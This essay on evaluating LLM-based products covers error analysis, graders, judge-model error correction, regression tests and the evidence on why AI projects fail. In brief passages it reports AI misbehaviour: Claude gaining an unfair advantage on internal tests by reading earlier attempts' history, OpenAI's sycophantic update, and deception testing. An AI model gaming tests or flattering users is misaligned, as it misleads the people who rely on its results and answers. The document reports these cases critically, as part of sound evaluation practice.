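Other studies suggest that a model is likely to miss distinctions between problems. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model sorted interview material into fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. That is a serious fault in error analysis, because a large group can contain problems that need different fixes. *AI Evals* gives the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) used manual sorting partly because of concern that a model would force new kinds of failure into familiar categories, but it did not test whether a model would do so.

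Models also struggle to write notes on difficult material. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), experts rated labels from six open models and three people. The models did better than the people on easy sentences but worse on complex ones, although the people tended to read too much into the sentences. The models were not the strongest available, so the gap on complex sentences may have narrowed since.

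Teams disagree about which half of the work to give to a model. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 1,000 errors, people reviewed every change it proposed, and a human expert did the final grouping. *AI Evals* recommends nearly the opposite. A person writes the first notes, because a model's early suggestions could bias the reader, and the model then proposes groups for the person to correct. Neither work compares the two arrangements. Labelling the 1,000 errors produced 415 different labels, which supports a worry researchers expressed in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) that checking a model's labels can become a large job in itself.

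The shop has only 32 notes from its random sample, so the reader can let a model suggest groups and then read every note. With 3,000 notes, she couldn't read them all, and the model's tendency to merge different problems would be much harder to notice.

### Does the reading pay for itself?

In October 2025, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Check Out Our Course on How to Build AI Agents!* that the "single biggest predictor" of whether people can build agents effectively is whether they know how to run a disciplined process of evaluation and error analysis. He had seen teams spend months tuning prompts and adding tools, only to reach a point where they could not improve further. A week later, in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, he made the claim about how quickly a team makes progress.

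Ng gives no statistics to support the word "predictor." The claim is the opinion of someone who has worked with many teams, and it appears in a letter announcing a course that teaches the process. Even if disciplined teams do progress faster, the reason may be that they have better engineers or more patient managers. Testing the claim would mean recording how a group of teams worked at the start and measuring their products months later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends error analysis, but acknowledges that it cites no controlled result showing that the procedure improves an agent.

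Reading traces takes time, but in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, Ng says a team can start with one trace or a handful and become more rigorous later. At two minutes each, the shop's 100 conversations take under three and a half hours to read, less time than the developers might spend on a week of prompt edits. Long agent runs take longer. The experts who labelled the Who&When collection of failed runs needed about 27 minutes per log, and at that pace 100 traces would take 45 hours. *AI Evals* recommends repeating the analysis, typically every two to four weeks. It reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 per cent of development time in its authors' projects, a share few managers would accept without seeing results first.

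The method also relies heavily on one person's judgement. *AI Evals* recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies, because having a single expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator", avoids long arguments about standards. But another expert might grade differently. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, two people judged whether 35 suspected failures were real, partly real or false alarms, and they agreed on 28. The expert may also care about different things from the customers. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians wanted correct thresholds for sugar and fibre, while ordinary users wanted clear ingredient lists and food they could afford. The shop can ask a colleague to grade 30 of the same conversations without seeing the first set of grades, and the expert can then write a rule to settle each disagreement.

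Reading traces can't reveal problems that the traces don't record. *When Errors Become Narratives* acknowledges that its own catalogue can't include failures nobody has noticed yet. A random sample does include people who gave up halfway through a conversation, which is how the shop learned that customers could not reach a human. The shop can also look up customers who stopped ordering after using the assistant and read their conversations as a separate batch. But if someone tried the assistant once, got an answer that looked correct to everyone, and bought their next boots elsewhere without typing why, the shop won't learn the reason from their conversation.

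## Turning known failures into tests that stay in use

After reading 100 conversations, the shop's developers changed the prompt so that the assistant offers a human agent to anyone who asks for one. They tried a few messages and the change worked. But sooner or later somebody will shorten the prompt or switch to a new model, and may undo the fix without noticing. The developers need a test that runs every time something changes.

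Not every failure needs a test. *AI Evals* advises teams to fix obvious gaps in the prompt first and build labour-intensive graders only for failures that persist. A few lines of code take little effort to write and maintain, but a judge model needs at least 100 human-labelled examples and weekly maintenance. The failure to offer a human agent was common but drew few complaints, so the shop can't rely on customers to report it if it comes back.

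### Writing the cases

The developers start with the criterion. According to Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test case. "The assistant offers an agent when the customer needs one" fails that standard, because colleagues will disagree about who needs one. The shop therefore narrows the criterion so that the assistant must offer an agent if the customer asks for a person or has rejected the same answer twice.

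Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures. A team can find them in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks developers make by hand before a release. The shop has ten from its reading and takes 15 more from old support tickets.

In all 25 cases the assistant should have offered an agent, so an assistant that transferred every customer would get full marks. Anthropic had this problem when it tested web search in Claude. It needed questions that call for a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests. So the shop adds 25 cases where the assistant should carry on without an agent.

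| What happens in the conversation | Should the assistant offer an agent? |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "Can I talk to someone?" | Yes |
| The customer gets the same gift card answer twice and says it doesn't help | Yes |
| The customer writes "Can someone tell me when you open?" | No |
| The customer dislikes the first answer but accepts a different one | No |

Each case gets a reference answer to show that a correct reply can pass. Each run also starts with a fresh copy of the shop's records. Otherwise, a test that refunds an order could make the next test fail because the order was already refunded. Leftover data can also raise scores. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking at the history of earlier attempts.

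### Code where a rule is enough

Anthropic recommends code as the grader wherever possible, and code can handle the customers who ask for a person. In plain pseudocode:

```
grade_request(case, trace):
    offered = trace contains a call to offer_agent
    if offered == case.should_offer:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The code checks for the tool call because an assistant can promise a human agent in dozens of ways. It doesn't check the steps that led to the call. Anthropic considers tests that require a particular sequence of steps too rigid, since AI agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect.

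Grading only the result also has problems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic thinks this gave the customer a better solution, though the airline might disagree. A shop that doesn't want its assistant to use loopholes has to say so in the criterion.

Code can't easily tell whether a customer has rejected the same answer twice, because the assistant may have reworded it. For that the shop uses a judge model:

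```
grade_stuck_customer(conversation):
    question = "Has the customer rejected the same answer twice?
                If so, did the assistant then offer an agent?
                Reply PASS if it did, or if this never happened.
                Reply FAIL if it did not.
                Reply UNKNOWN if you cannot tell."
    return judge_model(question, conversation)
```

The judge model looks for only one failure. *AI Evals* reports that asking a judge to find many kinds of error at once is the most common mistake, and recommends leaving out any part of the trace that the judge doesn't need. Anthropic suggests the "UNKNOWN" option to discourage the judge from inventing a verdict. At the shop, conversations marked "UNKNOWN" go to the customer service team member who read the original 100.

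### Checking the judge against a person

Judge models can be far too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs by school pupils. They passed more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. They can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of twelve current models on designs for computer hardware. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones. A team can't guess which way its own judge will err, so it has to measure two rates:

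- a, the share of truly good conversations that the judge passes
- b, the share of truly bad conversations that the judge fails

*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode. Suppose the shop's expert labels 200. The developers can put 40 in the judge's instructions as examples, use another 80 to improve the wording, and keep the last 80 for a single final check. Suppose those last 80 contain 40 good conversations and 40 bad ones. If the judge passes 38 of the good ones and fails 28 of the bad ones, a is 0.95 and b is 0.70.

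To get an even split like this, the developers have to search for bad conversations, since a random sample would contain too few. Changing the proportions this way doesn't distort a and b, because the developers calculate each rate separately. But if they find mainly the most blatant failures, b will be too high.

Many teams report only how often the judge and the person agree, which can be badly misleading when failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta in which two judges checked 1,000 answers, 83 of which violated a safety policy, for violations.

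| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable answers passed, out of 917 | 784 | 848 |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 85% | 90% |
| Average of the two rates (balanced accuracy) | 81% | 75% |

Judge B agrees with the labels more often but misses 36 of the 83 violations. A judge that passed everything would agree 92 per cent of the time and catch no violations. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a and b. In their simulations, this picked the best of three judges 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for raw agreement. The simulated judges ranged from perfect to worse than chance, so the advantage may differ among the judges a team would consider. Judge B could still be the better choice if a person has to review every alarm, because it raises 69 false alarms, compared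 with Judge A's 133.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the shop now runs its judge on 1,000 recent conversations that lasted more than six messages, and the judge passes 800. Some of those 800 are bad, and some of the 200 it failed are fine.

If the true pass rate is t, the judge passes a share a of the good conversations and a share 1 − b of the bad ones:

observed = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t)

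Collecting the terms that contain t gives:

observed = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1) × t

and solving for t gives:

true pass rate = (observed + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or 77 per cent. As a check, of 1,000 conversations, the 769 good ones would produce 731 passes and the 231 bad ones would produce 69, making 800.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the product's true pass rate. The shop's judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below 86 per cent and understates it when the true rate is higher. It also understates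 improvements, so a 10-point rise in the true rate would raise the observed rate by only 6.5 points.

The correction looks small, but the uncertainty is large. If the team treated the judge as perfect, 800 passes out of 1,000 would give an interval from about 78 to 82 per cent. Lee and colleagues' interval also allows for errors in a and b, and for the shop it runs from 67 to 91 per cent. Almost all the extra width comes from having only 80 labels, so running the judge on another 10,000 conversations would hardly narrow the interval. A small free program, *judgy* on PyPI, does the correction and calculates an interval.

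At this level of accuracy, using the judge doesn't reduce the labelling needed. If the expert had graded 80 random conversations by hand and passed 62, the interval would have been 67 to 85 per cent. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, for a given number of labels, grading by hand would have been more precise than using any of seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, a judge model did better than hand grading. The judge is still useful to the shop because it can check every new version overnight and show which conversations to read.

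### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by a + b − 1. If that number is close to zero, the judge passes good and bad conversations at nearly the same rate, and small changes in the observed rate produce large changes in the estimate. If a is 0.96 and b is 0.25, rates like those in *Beyond Consensus*, an observed rate of 80 per cent implies a true rate of 24 per cent, and 85 per cent implies 48 per cent. An observed rate of 70 per cent implies a true rate below zero. A team with such a judge should improve it or grade by hand.

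The correction also assumes that a and b stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this works only if the model's error rates are constant across all of them. When a team compares two versions of its product, the error rates may differ between the versions.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. One model, Gemma 3, was 4.8 points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both scores with the same rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a + b − 1 was 0.09) but was much better with Qwen's (0.38). Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points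 behind to 53 points ahead for Gemma, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

This was an extreme case with a poor judge. But a new prompt could easily make the shop's assistant more polite, and the judge might then miss more of the assistant's failures. Before announcing that the new prompt is better, the expert should label some conversations from both versions and check that a and b are similar.

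### Tests of ability and regression tests

Anthropic distinguishes ability tests, which measure what a product can do, from regression tests, which check whether it still does what it used to. Ability tests should start with a low pass rate, to give the team something to improve. Regression tests should stay near 100 per cent, so that any fall is a warning. Once the product reliably passes an ability test, the test can move to the regression set.

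The shop's 25 cases from old failures probably began as ability tests, since the assistant had failed all of them. After the prompt change, it passes most of them, and they become regression tests. In a new ability test, the assistant might have to sort out an order that arrived in three parcels with one item missing.

Even good regression tests won't all pass every time. If the shop has 50 tests and the assistant passes each one 99 per cent of the time, all 50 will pass in only 61 per cent of runs. A rule that blocks a change after any single failure would hold up about two in five harmless changes, and developers would soon learn to ignore it. The shop can instead rerun a failed test five times and block the change if most of the reruns fail.

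Descript, which makes video-editing software, keeps both kinds of test. Its team summarised a good edit as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". People graded the results at first. Judge models later took over, using criteria the product team wrote, with periodic human checks. Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by two Descript employees, adds that the tests replay real users' projects. When a new model comes out, the team gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. The team also uses signs of user dissatisfaction to help decide what to work on.

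Bolt, whose agent builds apps, combined three kinds of grader when it finally built its tests. A program analyses the code without running it, agents test the finished apps in a web browser, and judge models decide whether the agent followed instructions. Neither company's account includes figures for how much the tests improved the product.

Anthropic also recommends writing tests for an ability before building it, and Yan agrees. *AI Evals* generally advises against this because nobody can predict most of the ways a language model will fail. But it makes an exception for clear requirements, such as never mentioning a competitor, which narrows the disagreement.

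### Making the tests part of the work

A set of tests needs an owner. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it worked best to have a dedicated team maintain the software that runs the tests, while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the cases. A company with three developers can't dedicate a team to this, but it can name one person to repair broken tests, arrange for new labels and hand over the job before leaving.

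The people who talk to customers should be able to add test cases themselves. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to do this with Claude Code, which it sells. The shop would need only a form with three boxes: what the customer wrote, what the assistant should have done, and why.

The next rule is that nobody changes the prompt without showing test results from before and after. An online course from Anthropic gives an example set at an insurance company, where a coding agent follows a page of standing instructions. Someone shortens the page and removes a line against logging full responses, which looks redundant because other safeguards keep personal details out. The edit triggers the tests, and the agent logs a free-text note containing a customer's name and phone number. The general privacy check passes because nobody had marked that field as personal, but a more specific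 test fails, and the line goes back in before the edit takes effect.

At the shop, the rule has to cover help pages as well as the prompt, because an old help page caused the problem with the boots. The tests in Anthropic's example also run every night, so they could reveal a change that nobody at the company made, such as an update by the model's supplier.

A team can't find the gaps in its tests by running them. *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 live conversations a week between larger reviews, focusing on unusual ones, and turning any new kind of failure into a test case.

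After a serious failure, the team should ask which test should have caught it. The shop had no test for the promise of free return postage and needs to write one. It later had a test for the wrong returns deadline, but the copy of the help pages used for testing lacked the old page. The shop needs to fix that copy, and adding another test case wouldn't help. If a test failed and a manager released the product anyway, the problem is who has the authority to stop a release.

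Anthropic's course recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it, which then stays in the regression set. It also suggests measuring how long this takes and comparing the number of regressions that tests catch with the number that reach customers. A company could start tracking both measures right away, and they would be a better guide to whether its tests are useful than the number of tests.

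Some tests should be changed or removed over time. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 to 21 days, every test that expects 14 becomes wrong, and whoever changes the policy should update those tests at the same time. *AI Evals* also suggests running a test less often, or retiring it, once everything passes. Cost explains most of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's advice to keep the pass rate of regression tests near 100 per cent. When both always pass, a one-line code check can run on every change for almost nothing, while an expensive judge may need to run only every two weeks, unless it checks for something as serious as a legal assistant revealing confidential information.

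### What happens to tests over time

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tracked the testing of one marketing assistant with eight specialised agents over four weeks, 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. Each version had to meet thresholds for completed tasks, remembered context, speed, safety and cited sources. The full test set grew from 59 to 133 cases as the developers added problems they found while using the product themselves, failures that had blocked a release, and deliberately hostile requests.

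The thresholds blocked the first two versions, which cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one. Both had completed all of their tasks, so a team looking only at task completion would have released them. The tests ran quickly, at about six seconds for each additional case and 13 minutes for all 133.

However, all 36 later runs met the thresholds, so none of the added cases stopped a release. The cases may have helped the developers in other ways, and Maiorano says the results directed work towards particular errors. Four weeks on a product that had not yet reached outside customers is also too short to show whether anyone will still maintain the tests in a year.

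The evidence that tests decay is indirect. In mabl's *The 2026 State of Quality Engineering Report* (2026), 41 per cent of respondents named maintenance as their biggest problem in testing, 6 points more than in 2024. The survey covers software testing in general, and mabl sells a product that it says reduces maintenance. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) reports that of 28 public tools for testing how well models handle difficult inputs, 5 were active, 22 inactive and one archived. Many such tools start as research projects, which people may abandon sooner than tests a business depends on.

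Hosted models can also disappear. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that suppliers withdrew ten of the fifteen models named in one study within about ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. If the shop's judge model disappears, its old scores won't be comparable with those from a replacement. The developers can run the replacement on the 200 labelled conversations and measure a and b again without asking the expert for more labels. They should also save the assistant's raw answers, so that the new judge can grade last month's version too.

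### Tuning to the tests

A team that runs the same 50 cases before every release may end up with an assistant that handles those cases well and little else. This hardly matters when a case tests a fixed rule, because an assistant that has learned the 14-day limit for the test has also learned it for customers. It matters more when a case represents a range of situations. For example, if a customer in one test writes "this is going nowhere", a developer might tell the assistant to offer an agent whenever it sees those words. The test would then pass, but the assistant still wouldn't offer an agent to a customer who writes "you keep saying that".

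The shop can detect this by hiding half of its cases from the developers. If the assistant passes 24 of the 25 visible cases but only 18 of the 25 hidden ones, the developers have probably been fixing individual cases. A smaller gap could easily be luck.

Reserved cases also become less reliable as tests, because the developers fit the product to them a little whenever they use the scores to choose a prompt. The shop therefore needs to replace them regularly with conversations from the past week, which can't have influenced a prompt written earlier. New conversations may also contain failures that none of the old cases covered.

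Maiorano argues that the marketing assistant's tests avoided this problem, since the success rate fell as the test set grew, and a team that wrote tests to suit its product would see a steady or rising rate. But adding harder cases would lower the overall rate even if the developers had tuned the product closely to the old ones. Reporting results for the original 59 cases separately from the new ones would have made such tuning easier to detect.

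Because the tests keep changing, this year's score may not be comparable with last year's. *AI Evals* recommends tracking longer trends with business measures, such as how many customers leave. If the shop's test scores have risen for six months but just as many customers ring customer service after using the assistant, the developers should read some of those customers' conversations before writing more tests.

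## Is missing evaluation really the common cause of failed AI products?

Suppose the shop runs its tests every night, somebody reads 20 conversations a week, and the assistant gets 95 per cent of its answers right. A year later the shop shuts the assistant down anyway, because customers with a question about a return would rather phone. Missing evaluation didn't cause that failure. Husain's claim that unsuccessful products "almost always" share this root cause allows for such exceptions, but implies that they are rare.

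People who repeat the claim can mean at least three things. They may mean that missing evaluation causes products to fail, so tests would have saved many of them. They may mean only that a team without evaluation can't find out why its product is failing. Or they may mean that a team that evaluates well can expect to succeed. The closed assistant is a counterexample only to the third claim.

### Why looking at failures is not enough

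Husain noticed that the failed products he saw lacked evaluation. Whether this suggests that missing evaluation contributes to failure depends on how many successful products lacked it too. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical products.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| Tests | 200 | 50 | 80% |

Products with tests failed just as often as products without them. But a consultant who saw only the failed products would find that three quarters of them had no tests, and might naturally blame the lack of tests.

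AI products often reach users without a test set, as did 15 of the 20 agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews. Their developers used other methods, including A/B tests, which Husain counts as evaluation. Whether these agents reached users without evaluation therefore depends on how evaluation is defined.

Consultants also see an unusual selection of failures, because teams are more likely to hire an evaluation expert when they can't work out what is wrong. A team has no reason to hire one if its tests show that the assistant works and its usage figures show that nobody wants it.

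Success can also come before the tests, as it did for the app builder Bolt. Anyone who surveyed Bolt's developers afterwards would have recorded a successful product with good tests, and might have concluded that the tests caused the success. A company with paying customers can more easily spare an engineer to write tests than one that is running out of money.

Many people who make this claim also sell courses or tools. In *Eval Theatre*, the blogger Steve (2026) describes reading several comparisons of evaluation tools, each by a vendor that rated its own product best. In a polemic, *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit*, hacktrace accuses such vendors of selling complexity through courses, e-books and talks that sound impartial. But hacktrace also tells developers to work out which metrics matter for their own product, which is close to Husain's advice.

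Some people with less to gain agree with Husain. In July 2025 Willison, an independent developer, called a robust approach to evaluation the "single most important distinguishing factor" between reliable AI systems and ones whose developers just hope they work. That is an opinion about reliability, however, and a reliable product can still fail to find customers.

Hindsight makes the claim even harder to check, because for almost any failure someone can think of a test that would have caught it. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, critics could point to the lack of a sycophancy test, although the company had run many other tests. A fair study would rate each team's evaluation before anyone knew how its product had done. RAND and MIT's Project NANDA, which produced the two most quoted studies of failed AI projects, instead inferred causes from what people said about the outcome.

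### What RAND's interviewees blamed

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia. The report is often quoted for the figure that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, but RAND was citing other people's estimates.

ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* summarises the five causes that RAND drew from the interviews:

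- Leaders and technical staff misunderstand each other about the problem they want to solve.
- The organisation lacks the right data to train a model.
- The team cares more about using the latest technology than about solving the problem.
- The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage data and put a model into use.
- The task is too hard for AI.

Missing evaluation isn't on the list, but bad measurement is part of the misunderstanding between leaders and technical staff. RAND found that people sometimes fail to notice that a model's metrics "do not truly represent the metrics of success for its intended purpose". In one example, business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the most profitable price, but the data scientists may assume they want to sell as many items as possible.

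Leaders' impatience also hurt AI projects. One interviewee quoted in *AI Apocalypse*, a trade blog article, said that changing priorities and unrealistic deadlines meant teams often delivered models that were "50 percent of what they could have been". Better tests might have shown how much was missing, but would not have given those teams more time.

Other writers have made the findings sound firmer than they are. Vyborov (2025), in *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, writes that leadership caused 84 per cent of AI failures. That figure is the share of RAND's interviewees who blamed leadership, and RAND did not count failed projects. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* adds that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have inflated the blame placed on leaders. Executives might have given RAND a different explanation, as managers did at the carmaker Repenning and Sterman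 studied.

Many of RAND's examples also concern models that companies train on their own data. A shop that builds its assistant on a rented language model doesn't need training data, although the assistant still depends on accurate help pages.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, wrote that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They belong to or worked with Project NANDA, which develops software standards that let AI agents work together. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, though it didn't quite say that.

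The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. One chart in their report shows how far organisations got with two kinds of tool.

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

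The 95 per cent covers every organisation that did not successfully implement a task-specific tool, including the 40 per cent that never investigated one and another 40 per cent that investigated but never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, one in four succeeded, compared with four in five for general-purpose chatbots.

These are shares of organisations, so they don't show what proportion of pilots failed. A company that tried ten tools and kept one might well count as a success. The sample is also small. If the chart covers the 52 interviewed organisations, 5 per cent is about three of them, and the 95 per cent Wilson interval for three out of 52 runs from 2 to 16 per cent.

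The report defines success in more than one way. A note under the chart counts a tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires use beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators. If a tool plainly saved everyone an hour a week but nobody measured the effect, it would meet the chart's definition but not the appendix's.

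Critics have attacked both the definition of failure and the lack of data. The trade publication BigDATAwire objects that pilots without sustained profit gains counted as failures even if they did some good. arnon.dk's *MIT's 95% AI failure rate is wrong*, by someone at the software vendor Paid, objects to counting any pilot that never reaches full production. This objection is reasonable, because a two-week pilot can be useful by showing that an idea won't work. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* quotes Wharton professor Kevin Werbach as saying that Project NANDA should release its full data or retract the report.

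Challapally and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call the figures in the chart "directionally accurate" and say that six months may be too short to judge a complex system. Their own explanation is that most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to their users. They recommend tools that do both and list NANDA's own standards among the technologies that will help, so they too have a stake in that diagnosis.

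### Which of these causes would tests reveal?

The table lists causes from both studies, plus a lack of demand, and indicates whether testing the product would have exposed each one. These answers are judgements, since neither study checked this.

| Cause | Example | Would tests have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | The algorithm maximises sales when the business wants profit | Only if the business helped write the tests, or a trial tracked profit |
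| Poor data | A website records which links people clicked but not which ones they saw | Partly, since tests made from the same records have the same gap |
| Needless technology | A team trains a model where a few simple rules would do | Yes, if the team also tests the rules |
| Poor infrastructure | The model can't run on the company's live systems | Only a test on those systems would |
| Task too hard | Leaders expect something no current model can do | Yes, which would save money but not the product |
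| No memory of feedback | The tool repeats a mistake that users have already corrected | Yes, if the test covers several sessions |
| Poor fit with the work | The tool doesn't connect to the sales software | No, but a short pilot would |
| No demand | Customers would rather ring | No, but usage figures would |

Evaluation would have missed several of these failures if it means only testing the product's answers. If it also includes pilots, A/B tests and usage figures, it would have revealed nearly all of them, but often only after the company had paid for a working product.

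Writing tests can reveal much earlier that a team is solving the wrong problem. To write a test case for the pricing algorithm, someone has to say what a good price is. If a business leader defines it, the misunderstanding may come out before anyone trains a model. If the data scientists write the cases alone, they will build their mistake into the tests, and the algorithm will pass.

One of Challapally and colleagues' interviewees said that her law firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because its output was consistently better. The vendor said that its tool used the same underlying technology. The firm would probably have learned that ChatGPT was better in a few days if, before buying, it had run 20 old contracts through both tools and asked its lawyers to grade the results without knowing which tool had produced them.

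The people interviewed in both studies may also not have known why their projects failed. Challapally and colleagues asked executive sponsors and frontline users to rate how often they met various barriers. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, followed by concerns about the model's output quality. These could easily be the same problem, because people stop using a tool that gives bad answers, and a sponsor who never reads the answers sees only staff who resist change. Someone would have to grade the answers to find out whether they were the reason people stopped using the tool.

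So these studies can't refute the claim that teams without evaluation misjudge their failures. If that claim is true, the explanations that RAND and NANDA collected are less reliable than they look. The same doubt applies to a consultant's explanation, unless the consultant has examined the product.

Watching projects as they happen avoids some of this. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes how Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent October 2019 to December 2023 with software developers at a multinational fashion company. Karunakaran traces the trouble to the "very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. This fits RAND's finding about misunderstandings, but it comes from a single company and mostly from before language models were common in business.

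The claim about diagnosis has better support than the claim about failure, but it needs narrowing. The shop's developer could have found the old returns page by opening one trace, without writing any tests. The practitioners who described the results-actionability gap to van der Maden and colleagues had also found that tests don't always reveal the cause of a failure. Finding the cause therefore seems to require looking closely at what the product did. A stored set of tests mainly helps show how common the failure is and whether a change has fixed it.

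### Do teams that evaluate do better?

Challapally and colleagues come close to reporting a link between evaluation and results. The most successful buyers in their sample judged tools by "operational outcomes, not model benchmarks". But the researchers don't report how many buyers did this, or how many unsuccessful buyers did it too.

The definition in their appendix also creates part of the link between missing evaluation and failure. If success requires measurable performance indicators, a company that measures nothing can't count as successful, however useful its tool is.

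The same report found that about 67 per cent of tools developed with an outside partner reached deployment, compared with 33 per cent of those built in-house. The researchers warn that the companies that chose partners may have differed in other ways, such as their skill at buying software. Companies that evaluate carefully may also be better run, so the same warning applies to any link between evaluation and success.

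Vendors' data don't settle the question either. *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, by the software engineer Tian Pan (2025), cites a survey by LangChain, which sells evaluation tools. In the survey, 52 per cent of organisations ran offline evaluations, 37 per cent evaluated live traffic, and 32 per cent named quality as the biggest barrier to putting a product into use. Pan says this is "not a coincidence", but the percentages don't show whether the organisations that named quality were the ones that didn't run evaluations. Teams that evaluate their products might even be more likely to name quality, because they can see how often their products are wrong.

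General business surveys don't examine evaluation closely enough to help answer this question. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) describes a year in which companies built the technology more deeply into their work and began to expect tangible results. We would expect mixed results whether or not evaluation matters.

The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest how a team can deploy a product with few tests. Many teams limited the harm from wrong answers. One agent for investigating software faults could write reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Other teams released their agents to employees first, or required a person to approve important steps. In the accompanying survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

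These limits partly replace evaluation before release, because a person checks the work as it happens. But the company has to keep paying that person, and the agent can do less. The study can't show how well the approach works, because it covered only agents that had reached live or pilot use and so missed teams that tried the same thing and gave up.

### Tests that change nothing

In his blog post, Steve argues that most teams had no tests in 2025, and that by August 2026 most serious AI products had them but many teams learned nothing from them. A score might rise from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what either number meant, and nobody would have acted differently if it had fallen. He suggests asking a team to name the last decision a test result changed, such as delaying a release or rejecting a new model.

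This is one person's impression after a summer of reading, and he gives no count of such teams. But it matches OpenAI's admission that it had used its tests of deception more to track progress than to block releases. If half of the surveyed teams that report having tests ignore the results, comparing them with teams that have no tests will understate how much good testing helps.

Even when a team acts on its test results, the tests may not measure what decides whether the product survives. The shop's test cases come from conversations with people who chose to use the assistant, so they can show whether it answers questions about returns correctly, but not whether customers want to ask an assistant about returns at all. The post-mortems from OpenAI and Anthropic describe products that got worse even though both companies had far more tests than the shop. Evaluation is still useful, but it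 isn't sufficient, because tests can have gaps and customers may not want the product.

### The dispute over coding tools

In 2025 developers argued about whether some of the most successful AI products had needed formal evaluation. Most of the argument was about coding assistants. In *How to Master AI Evals*, the podcaster Aakash told Husain and Shankar, "I heard Claude doesn't use evals", and Husain called it a "crazy controversy".

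The sceptics have a good case when it comes to coding assistants. The people who build them are expert programmers who use them all day, so they are often the first to encounter bad code, and they know what good code would have looked like. Outside users are programmers too, so they complain quickly and in detail, and an A/B test can show which version they prefer. Such a team may learn more from a morning's work with its own assistant than from a hundred test cases.

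Claude Code's developers relied on feedback at first, which supports the sceptics. Anthropic later added tests and says they helped to identify problems and guide improvements, so this later period supports the sceptics less.

Husain replied to Aakash that everyone building a real product needs evaluation, but that some teams can be less rigorous because somebody else has done the work for them. The companies that train the models test them on large amounts of code, so a coding product benefits from those tests even if its own developers write none. Shankar added that a team might improve its product through daily use or a systematic process, "but you have to do them".

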